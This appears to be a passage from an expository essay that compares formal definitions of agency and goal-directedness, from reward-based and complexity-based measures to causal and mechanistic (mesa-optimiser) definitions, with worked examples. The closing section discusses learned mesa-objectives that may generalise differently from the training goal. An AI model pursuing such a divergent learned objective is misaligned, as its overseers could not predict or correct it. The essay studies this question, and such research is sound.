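| Seek A | stay | move | 0.25 | 0.25 |
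| Seek B | move | stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always stay | stay | stay | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Always move | move | move | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Here, a policy counts as an agent if it is uniquely optimal for some allowed reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more from either starting place, and uniquely optimal if it is the only optimal one. We first define earnings as the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

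The first case allows rewards for places only. The robot earns a for every step that ends at A and b for every step that ends at B. If a is larger than b, "seek A" earns a at every step from either start. Each of the other three policies ends its first step at B from at least one start, so it earns less from there. "Seek A" is therefore uniquely optimal, and by the same argument "seek B" is uniquely optimal when b is larger. If a and b are equal, all four policies tie. The agents are therefore "seek A" and "seek B", with probability 0.5 under both the learner and the baseline, so the learner has no bias toward agents.

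If goals can also include a penalty for moving, c, which may be zero or more, "seek A" and "seek B" still qualify because c can be zero. "Always stay" also qualifies. When a and b are zero and c is 1, it loses nothing, while every other policy loses 1 on its first step from at least one place and never recovers it.

"Always move" does not qualify. If a is at least as large as b, "seek A" does at least as well from either start. From B, both policies move to A on the first step and earn a − c. On every other step, from either start, "seek A" earns a, while "always move" earns either a − c or b − c, neither of which is more than a. If b is larger, "seek B" does at least as well by the same reasoning. So three policies are agents, and their combined probability is 0.9 under the learner and 0.75 under the baseline, which means the learner is biased toward agents.

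Next, allow any reward on each of the four transitions (staying at A, staying at B, moving from A to B, and moving from B to A), but judge policies by their long-run average. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) defines this average, for rewards on states, as

r_π = lim_{T→∞} E_π[ (1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} r(S_t) ],

where S_t is the state at step t. With rewards on transitions, the term r(S_t) becomes the reward for the transition at step t.

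Let x be the reward for staying at A, y the reward for staying at B, and z the average of the two rewards for moving. From either start, "seek A" averages x, "seek B" averages y and "always move" averages z, because a single first step doesn't affect the long-run average. "Always stay" averages x from A and y from B. If x is strictly the largest, "seek A" is uniquely optimal, since "always stay" averages only y from B. Likewise, "seek B" is uniquely optimal if y is strictly the largest, and "always move" is if z is strictly the largest. "Always stay" can be optimal from both starts only if x and y are equal and at least as large as z, but "seek A" and "seek B" are then just as good, so "always stay" is never uniquely optimal. The agents now have probability 0.6 under the learner and 0.75 under the baseline, so the learner is biased against agents.

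Finally, we can still allow any rewards on transitions but count only the next step. For any of the four policies, we can assign a reward of 1 to the two transitions it makes and 0 to the other two. That policy then gets 1 from either starting state, and any other policy gets 0 from at least one. All four policies are therefore agents, so it is empty to claim that a learning algorithm is biased toward agents.

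| Allowed rewards | How the policy is judged | Learner | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places only | discounted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Places and a cost of moving | discounted sum | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Any transition rewards | long-run average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Any transition rewards | next step only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same learner, baseline and policies. The two biased verdicts differ because the learner puts 40 per cent of its probability on "always stay". An observer who allows a penalty for moving can say that a robot that always stays wants to save energy, but one who considers only the long-run average can't, because the penalty for a single move vanishes in the average.

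The time horizon matters as much as the rewards. With arbitrary transition rewards and a discounted sum, the construction from the last row works at any discount rate, so the claim is equally empty for far-sighted and short-sighted robots. The long-run average excludes "always stay" only because rewards from any finite number of early steps don't affect it.

### One policy, many goals

Even after settling on a reward class, an observer usually can't tell which reward in it a policy serves. Suppose the robot seeks A and the discount rate is 0.9. It might earn 1 for every step that ends at A, or it might earn 10 for entering A, lose 10 for leaving A, and earn nothing for staying anywhere. Both rewards rank all policies in the same way, even though they sound like different motives.

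They are related by potential shaping, which assigns each place s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 at A and 0 at B. Staying at A is then worth 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, moving to A is worth 1 + 9 = 10, leaving A is worth −10, and staying at B is still worth 0. Along any path, what one step adds for arriving at a place cancels what the next step subtracts for starting there. Only −Φ of the path's starting place remains, which is the same for every policy.

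*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the older result that potential shaping preserves optimal policies, and characterises every change to a reward that preserves them. It notes that researchers commonly respond to ambiguity about the reward by adding assumptions until only one reward remains, and it describes instead how much ambiguity each assumption leaves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the observer's data as a function f of the true reward R*. Two rewards with the same value of f are indistinguishable, however much data the observer collects. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy, since any reward with the same optimal policies will do.

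Many rewards can lie behind the same policy. This isn't a problem for the definition in the two-place example either, because a policy needs only one allowed reward to qualify. It matters once the observer weights the goals, because those rewards may have very different weights. The observer could add up all their weights or look for the single best reward. Xu and Rivera's measure and Kosoy's measure correspond roughly to these two options.

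### Counting the rewards that favour a policy

Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use this difference to measure goal-directedness. They start from a Markov decision process without a reward, which is a set of states and actions with a rule for how each action changes the state. They then describe three ways of drawing a policy at random.

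Uniform policy sampling (UPS) gives every policy the same probability. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws each transition's reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, then returns an optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same but sets the rewards on some transitions to zero. Xu and Rivera treat sparsity as a form of simplicity, because a goal that involves only a few transitions can be specified more briefly. They also expect sparse rewards to favour far-sighted policies, because reaching a rewarded state means crossing many unrewarded ones. Since real systems are rarely exactly optimal, they suggest drawing near-optimal policies as well.

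The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

This measures how typical a policy is of systems that maximise randomly chosen rewards. It looks like the ratio that defines a learner's bias, but it doesn't involve a learner.

In the two-place robot example, with random transition rewards and a discount rate of 0.9, UPS returns "always stay" in 25 per cent of draws. URS returns it in only about 3 per cent, because it is optimal only when staying at A and staying at B are worth nearly the same. The goal-directedness of "always stay" is therefore about 0.12. Weighting makes this policy rare even though the rewards that would justify it are still allowed.

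The average of G over policies drawn by UPS is always 1, because multiplying each G(π) by P(π | UPS) gives back the URS probabilities, which sum to one. So if UPS is also the baseline, we can compare average scores by checking only whether the learner's average G is above or below 1. The values for three of the cases in the two-place example are as follows.

| Random rewards | Seek A | Seek B | Always stay | Always move | Learner's average |
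|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On places | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On transitions, long-run average | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.825 |
| On transitions, next step only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, "always move" wins when the average of two random rewards is higher than both of two single ones, which happens 7 times in 24. The other 17 draws in 24 split evenly between "seek A" and "seek B". The graded score gives the same verdicts as the yes-or-no definition, so switching to it doesn't remove the dependence on the reward class.

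The last row also bears on Xu and Rivera's argument, which they acknowledge is loose, that policies concerned only with immediate reward will tend to have low goal-directedness. Whether they do depends on how far ahead the observer looks when computing the optimal policies. If the observer looks only one step ahead, URS in the two-place example is the same as UPS, and every policy scores exactly 1.

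Calculating G directly would require going through all possible reward functions, and a tiny change in a reward can change which policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera estimate it with a classifier instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and shows the classifier only the policy. Write p for the probability that the policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule,

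p = 0.5 P(π | URS) / (0.5 P(π | URS) + 0.5 P(π | UPS)).

Cancelling the halves and dividing top and bottom by P(π | UPS) gives p = G / (G + 1), and hence

G = p / (1 − p).

A policy that the classifier assigns to URS with probability p = 0.8 therefore has a goal-directedness of 4. This probability corresponds to the agent-device posterior, except that uniformly random policies replace the mixture of devices. If UPS and USS policies are so easy to tell apart that p is always near 0 or 1, Xu and Rivera suggest comparing USS with URS and URS with UPS, then multiplying the two ratios.

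This works only if the classifier's input has enough information about the policy. If the input is only a count of how often the policy stays put, the classifier gives the same score to every policy with the same count. It then estimates the ratio for that count, averaged over policies that may differ in everything else.

### Tests on random problems and a language model

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.9. Every action led to a definite next state, and every state had at least one action that left the system where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half the problems and generated a random policy for the other half. Then they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

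The most useful clue was the self-loop, a choice to remain in the same state forever. The number of states within one step of those the policy visited came second, and the time the policy took to enter a repeating cycle came third. A policy was less likely to have come from reward sampling if it had more self-loops, and more likely if it had more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who argued that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the regression. "Always stay" consists entirely of self-loops, so it would presumably get a low score here as well.

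So the measure detects something real in these problems, but two other results limit what one can conclude. The classifiers failed to separate USS from URS, the comparison meant to pick out simple goals. And when Xu and Rivera made the transitions less structured, drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for each, the most common optimal policy turned up only one to three times. They describe the distribution as roughly uniform, which would put G near 1 for every policy. If the problems were the same size as before, there were 4^10 policies, or about a million. An exactly uniform distribution would also produce a maximum of two or three. But a policy ten times as likely as average would be expected only 0.1 times in 10,000 draws, so the sample could easily miss it.

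Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard simulated game with 500 states and 6 actions. Classifiers learned to tell whether a policy came from training on sparse or dense random rewards, but Xu and Rivera call the further tests inconclusive. In one, they switched 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies were no longer optimal for any value function under another definition of coherence, yet the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were tracking how often a policy stayed in the same state.

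The largest experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of it on school mathematics problems. The training loss covered every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text in the dense version, and one or ten randomly chosen tokens in the sparse versions. They trained a classifier on the models' activations, the signals inside the network, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense models. Its accuracy on the dense models was above 70 per cent. In a preliminary test, the classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between whole answers, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

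This shows that fine-tuning leaves a trace that carries over to a second dataset, but it is weak evidence about goals. Averaged over the random choice of token, the one-token loss is essentially the same as the loss over all tokens. The two kinds of training therefore have nearly the same optimum, whereas in the small decision problems a sparse reward and a dense reward usually have different optimal policies. The two kinds of training differ mainly in how noisy the updates are, so the classifier may well be detecting noisier training. Xu and Rivera warn that it may have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process. They also note that they did not test other types of model and that nobody has a ground truth for goal-directedness outside toy examples.

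Later work on language models has mostly avoided choosing a reward class by fixing one goal in advance. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, judged every move against one known goal square and found that the model's behaviour became less stable farther from that square.

### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, allows every computable goal but charges for complicated ones. Her measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. For a policy π, it is

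g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min { K(π′) : E_{ζ_M π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M π}[U] } − K(U, M) ].

U is a utility function that gives each infinite history of observations and actions a number from 0 to 1. M is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and it determines ζ_M, a prior over environments that favours those with short programs on M. Each pair of U and M is an interpretation of the policy π as having certain goals and beliefs. The minimum is the length of the shortest policy π′ that does at least as well as π under that interpretation. The formula then subtracts K(U, M), the length of the shortest description of the interpretation, and "sup" takes the largest difference across all interpretations.

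For example, suppose the shortest program for a chess-playing policy is 100,000 bits long, and that the goal of winning, plus suitable beliefs about the game and the opponents, takes 2,000 bits. If no policy shorter than 60,000 bits wins as often, the score is at least 58,000. The contrived goal of making exactly the moves that the policy makes takes about 100,000 bits to state, because it contains the whole policy. The shortest policy that does as well at that goal can't be longer than 100,000 bits either, since the policy does as well as itself. The construction that made every policy optimal is therefore still allowed, but its score is about zero.

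Kosoy interprets g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. For a computable policy, g can't be much larger than K(π). It is infinite for AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that plans over all computable environments. Using a different reference machine to measure complexity changes g only slightly.

A reader of Kosoy's article objected that explicit optimisers can be very short. In the chess example, a program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game needs little more than the rules, the goal and the beliefs, though it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. If it is 3,000 bits long and wins at least as often as the original policy, the score from the goal of winning falls from 58,000 to at most 1,000. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards the version without limits on computation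 as a toy model. A realistic version would also penalise running time, and the observer would then have to choose how heavily to weight time and memory.

She also gives a variant that averages over interpretations, weighting simpler ones more heavily, instead of taking the best one. It is an open problem whether this variant agrees with g up to a constant, so the choice between adding up goals and picking one is unsettled here too, though it may not matter.

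Even when a policy gets a perfect score, we may not be able to tell which goal it has. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI-like planning for two utility functions produces the same policy, the functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and zero point. A reader asked about a Go program that values some weird position at −1.01 instead of −1. If the winning strategy never reaches that position, the program plays the same way. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested that a modified version might hold.

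She also conjectures that if a computable process uses random bits to generate policies, their average g is at most about the complexity of the process. A training run with random starting weights is such a process if the training data and environment count as part of it. If the conjecture is true, a short procedure applied to simple data could not produce highly agentic policies on average. It would rule out much less for modern training, because the data alone take an enormous number of bits to describe.

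Nobody can compute g in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. g is also too coarse to be useful for very small systems. The four policies of the two-place robot each take only a few bits to describe beyond a fixed overhead, so all four score close to zero. At a threshold of 100 bits, for example, none would be an agent, and the ratio that defines a bias would be zero divided by zero.

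## Which solutions count if an agent is whatever would act differently when its actions had different effects?

Kosoy's measure is too coarse for the two-place robot because the robot has so little behaviour to compress. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about Orseau and colleagues' approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, no goal can make their description much shorter. They add that anyone who looks only at what a system does may mistake an accident for a purpose. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

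Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition depends on changes that may never happen, so they state it using causal models, which give such changes a precise meaning.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal model has variables and a rule for each one that determines its value from other variables and some randomness. The model's graph has an arrow from W to V if the rule for V uses the value of W. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, an intervention could fix a sprinkler "on", or make it depend on the soil instead of the clock.

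The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

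This graph shows what the mouse's choice affects, but not why the mouse makes it. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, given by p; the mechanism of U is the usual location of the cheese, given by q; and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Mechanisms can also affect one another. Changing the cheese's usual location may change the mouse's decision rule, but it does not affect how slippery the ice is.

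The mouse can respond only if it finds out about the change. Suppose an experimenter puts it in the grid repeatedly. To change a mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change in every round, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and counts how often it goes each way. To intervene on an ordinary variable, the experimenter changes it in a single round after the mouse's habits have formed, so the mouse has no chance to adapt.

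### How experiments identify decisions and utilities

Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.70 for the original values. Going left gets it with probability 0.30. The table shows what a mouse that wants cheese would do after various changes to the mechanisms, assuming it goes right when it has no reason to prefer either side.

| Change | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Choice |
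|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| A coin toss awards the cheese, with p = 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
| Mouse always slides right, with q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | right |
| Mouse always slides right, with q = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | right |

The discovery procedure starts by finding the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. With three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, there are 30 ordered pairs to test. In this example, the decision rule responds to both p and q.

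The experimenter then has to separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. When a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where the mouse is, the decision rule no longer responds to p. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. The response to q can't be explained this way, because no other ordinary variable in the model depends on U, so U can't be a means to anything else.

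The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice will bring about. If the mouse slides right whatever it chooses, its decision rule no longer responds to q, which is what we would expect if the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's "terminal" if it survives when nothing depends on the first variable but disappears when nothing depends on the second. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither.

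Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the best decision rule available, given how the other agents respond.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way. Otherwise the mouse might change sides for no reason in the last three rows of the table, and the experimenter would record a false arrow.
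- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn of the change.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another in the graph and separate from those of other agents.

The last assumption fails when a robot assistant shares the utility of the person it helps, and the procedure then treats the two as a single agent. It also fails when an agent can affect its own utility only by changing how another agent decides, in which case the procedure does not detect the first agent.

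These assumptions describe ideal decision-makers, so the theorem is about labelling a system already made up of them. It does not establish that a half-trained network that passes the tests is an agent in any further sense. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds decisions but may produce false positives. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the model.

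### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Under the causal definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it to turn the heater on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

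They draw the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. After training, the weights are frozen, and the policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, while the learned policy usually isn't.

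This definition excludes many solutions that look like agents under the intentional-stance definition. If someone swaps the wires to the robot vacuum cleaner's wheels, the command to turn left makes it turn right. The dust-seeking robot then turns away when it sees dust on its left, and it will keep doing this unless something in the network detects the error and compensates. It responds to where the dust is but not to what its commands do, so the definition excludes it along with the robot that follows a fixed route. The definition would presumably exclude AlphaGo's policy network too, because the frozen network would go on choosing the same moves if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

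### Whether retraining counts as adapting

Anyone who claims that a learner is biased toward agents in the causal sense has to say whether retraining counts as adapting. Suppose 5 per cent of the baseline's controllers would detect miswired wheels within a few minutes and reverse their commands, without any change to their weights. The learner returns such a controller in 2 per cent of runs. If retraining doesn't count, the ratio of the learner's rate to the baseline's is 0.4, so the learner is biased away from agents.

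If retraining does count, every controller the manufacturer trains is an agent, because the same training process would have produced a different controller for a robot with miswired wheels. But every controller in the baseline is then an agent too. If the baseline draws random weights until some of them clean the flat, then with miswired wheels it would keep drawing until it found weights that worked. Both probabilities are therefore one, and the claim that the learning algorithm is biased toward agents is empty.

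The learner does the retraining, so retraining can't distinguish one of its solutions from another. One could instead give each solution a fixed amount of further training from its own weights, such as 1,000 updates with the miswired wheels. Only some solutions would recover, so the agentic set would no longer include all of them. But this test would measure how easily a solution's weights can be changed, and a robot that follows a fixed route might recover as quickly as one that seeks dust.

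Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for thermostats. But people who worry about learned agents usually want to know what a trained system will do when circumstances change and nobody retrains it. So for claims about a learner's bias, it seems better not to count changes in behavior that require retraining.

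### Solutions that adapt within a single run

A network with frozen weights can still adapt if it has memory. A policy assigns actions to whole histories, so a fixed policy can produce different habits after different experiences. "Changing its policy" then has to mean changing the decision rule the system follows after it has had a chance to learn about the new situation.

If we judge by how often it chooses each side, a mouse can pass the tests for an agent while remembering only one bit, which way to go next. Suppose the mouse repeats its last choice if that choice got the cheese and switches otherwise. With the original ice and cheese, it chooses right 70 per cent of the time, whichever side it chose last. If the cheese is usually on the left, it chooses right only 30 per cent of the time. If the mouse always slides right, it chooses each side half the time, whether q is 0.9 or 0.1.

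It isn't a very good agent. With the original ice and cheese, it gets the cheese in 58 per cent of rounds, whereas a mouse that always went right would get it in 70 per cent. A thermostat could qualify similarly if it had an extra rule reversing its output whenever the temperature moved in the wrong direction for ten minutes. If any adaptation is enough, the agentic set will include some trivial rules. A useful definition has to specify which changes the system must adapt to, how long it has, and how well it must perform afterwards.

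In a later post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by making changes on different timescales, and its effectiveness by comparing the system's performance with and without a change. They also use Dennett's classification, which groups agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. They think language models probably belong to the last and highest group, because people can teach them some things in the prompt (the text given to the model) and because they learn a great deal from human writing in training.

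The conclusion about frozen policies therefore may not apply to language models. Suppose a language model is playing a game with two doors, and someone tells it that the prize has moved to the left. If it now chooses the left door, it has responded to the change without retraining. But it might be choosing that door only because the message mentioned it. To test this, one could also tell the model that its choice no longer affects whether it gets the prize. If its choice still follows the prize's location, the model isn't responding in order to get the prize, so the arrow isn't terminal.

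### What adaptation implies about a model of the world

A solution that performs well after many different changes must contain information about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for agents that are told what has changed and adapt without retraining.

The proof finds the point at which a change alters the best decision. Suppose the mouse now only has to guess which side the cheese is on, and its guess doesn't move anything. The cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9, but with probability m someone puts it on the left. The probability that it is on the right is then 0.9(1 − m), which falls to one half when m = 4/9. If the mouse always makes the best guess, it will switch from right to left at that point. An observer who knows what the mouse is trying to do and sees where it switches can work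 out that the original probability was 0.9.

The method still works approximately if the mouse sometimes makes a slightly worse guess. Regret is the expected utility of the best choice minus the expected utility of the actual choice. If the mouse's regret is at most 0.1, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.39 and m = 0.50, so the observer's estimate of the original probability will be between 0.82 and 1.

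Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all tasks satisfying their assumptions, optimal policies reveal the entire causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes. When regret is small, one can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

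The result requires the agent to cope with every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of these interventions. Some change in the environment must also alter the best decision. The most restrictive assumption is that the decision doesn't influence the environment variables that the utility depends on. This excludes the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position, and most reinforcement learning, where actions affect later states. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, because they use this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

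*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to affect the environment, but varies the agent's goals while keeping the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of each action's effects are fixed. The agent can observe which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

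To recover the probability that an action has a certain outcome, they give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the mouse has a 0.75 probability of not slipping when it goes right. It will try to go right 100 times, and it can aim for either at most r tries without a slip or more than r. The second goal is easier when r is small, and the first is easier when r is large. An optimal agent switches between them at about r = 75, which reveals the probability.

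For an imperfect agent, the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.09 for n = 51 and about 0.009 for n = 5,001. So an agent that succeeds at sufficiently long sequences must encode an accurate model in its policy, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for all goals about the immediate next state without revealing anything about these probabilities.

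They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about failure rates. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem covers only fully observed environments and policies that don't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) announces an extension to partly observed environments and randomness.

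Neither theorem implies that the agent searches or plans. Richens and colleagues say theirs proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would encode the same model. Their result doesn't apply to a vacuum cleaner with one built-in goal, because the method requires giving the agent different goals.

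A system can also adapt without containing such a model. The one-bit mouse responds when someone moves the cheese, but it has no estimate of where the cheese usually is or how slippery the ice is. It adapts by trial and error, a case that Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover. We can therefore infer something about the information a solution contains if it meets a demanding version of the causal definition, but perhaps very little if it meets only a lenient one.

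### Agency that depends on training history

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) also thinks that the training process matters, but draws almost the opposite conclusion about frozen policies. On this view, an agent is a system that has learned to produce some of its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

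Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. A move that scores no points may still be worth making if it leads to a position where the system can score many. DQN's training passes credit back from the later points to the earlier move, so the system learns to make the move because of what it leads to. Butlin contrasts this with AlexNet, which learned to classify images by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. AlexNet's label for one image doesn't affect which image it receives next, so it can't learn to choose a label for the sake of later results.

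A policy that learned in the way DQN did remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its outputs still result from training that was sensitive to what its actions led to. Butlin finds some appeal in the view that only systems that can still learn are agents, but prefers to judge an action by how it came about. So a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically to DQN, because its own training wasn't sensitive to what the moves led to.

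The table compares the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues discuss only the thermostat and the frozen policy, so the other entries in the two middle columns come from applying their definition to Butlin's cases.

| System | Causal definition, without retraining | Causal definition, including the creation process | Butlin's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
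| Supervised copy of that policy | Usually no | Yes, if the policy it copies would adapt | No |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | Yes, if someone tells it about the change | Yes | No |

Butlin also denies that language models are agents when their only training is to predict the next word of existing text, because their predictions don't affect the text they see next in training. Further training by reinforcement learning could presumably change this.

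Butlin wants to explain why researchers call reinforcement-learning systems agents but not most supervised systems, and the criterion may do that well. But it can't be used to state a bias within reinforcement learning. The vacuum cleaner with a fixed route and the one that seeks dust both learned their movements because those movements led to more dust later. By this criterion, both are agents, and so is every other controller that learned to clean the flat this way. Butlin allows that systems become agents gradually during training, but this doesn't distinguish between two fully trained controllers.

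Changing the baseline doesn't help. If the baseline is another reinforcement-learning procedure, both probabilities are one. If it consists of random weights that happen to clean the flat, none of its controllers is an agent, because none has learned anything. Yet some of those controllers could have the same weights as a trained one. The same solution would then count as an agent in the numerator of the ratio but not in the denominator, so Butlin's criterion doesn't define a set of solutions. One could still use it to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but the difference would follow from the definition, and no experiment on the trained systems could change it.

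## Which solutions count if an agent is whatever searches or plans internally?

Butlin's criterion can classify two networks with identical weights differently if their histories differ. The mechanistic definition always classifies such networks the same way, because it depends only on whether the computation their weights carry out searches or plans using a represented objective.

In an influential version of this definition, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options (possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. SGD is an optimiser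 because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with a low error. If the network it returns is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

Knowing a network's mesa-objective can help us predict what it will do in new situations when its behaviour in training is not enough. Suppose a network learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" explain its behaviour equally well. If the network searches for routes using one of these as its objective, that objective determines whether it heads for the doors or the furniture in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

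*Behavior versus structure* claims more broadly that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, but that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others. The chess experiments described below count against the claim that structure implies behaviour.

### Options, search and explicit objectives

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Each part of their definition has borderline cases.

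The options can be possible outputs, which seems to make the definition too broad. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories by scoring each label and returning the one with the highest score. Read literally, the definition might include this network, but Hubinger and colleagues say image classifiers in general are not optimisers. We could exclude the network by requiring a system to score options by their predicted results. The classifier's score for "cat" describes the photograph, not what would happen if the network answered "cat".

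This doesn't settle whether DQN, the Atari-playing system, counts. DQN estimates how much future reward each move will bring and makes the move with the highest estimate, so it scores moves by their expected results. Yet Hubinger and colleagues discuss whether a DQN system might learn to search internally, which suggests that they don't count ranking moves this way as search.

It is also unclear how much a system has to do to count as searching. It doesn't have to list every option, because SGD counts as a search and only improves one setting of the weights repeatedly. But a system can also find the best option without considering any others. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner uses av + b/v units of energy per metre at speed v, where the first term comes from drag and the second from running its electronics. One program tries a hundred speeds and keeps the one that uses the least energy. Another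 calculates the best speed directly, using the formula √(b/a). If a is 1 and b is 0.04, both choose 0.2 metres per second. Only the first program searches, but this difference doesn't seem to matter if we are worried about what the robot will do.

The requirement that the objective be explicit raises a similar problem. Suppose the vacuum cleaner plans its route by searching a map outward from its current position, one square at a time in every direction, until it finds a dusty square. The program explicitly checks whether each square is dusty, but it never calculates a distance. It always finds the nearest dust because of the order in which it checks the squares. So "reach dust" is an explicit objective and "reach the nearest dust" is not, although the second describes what the program does more accurately.

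### Looser definitions

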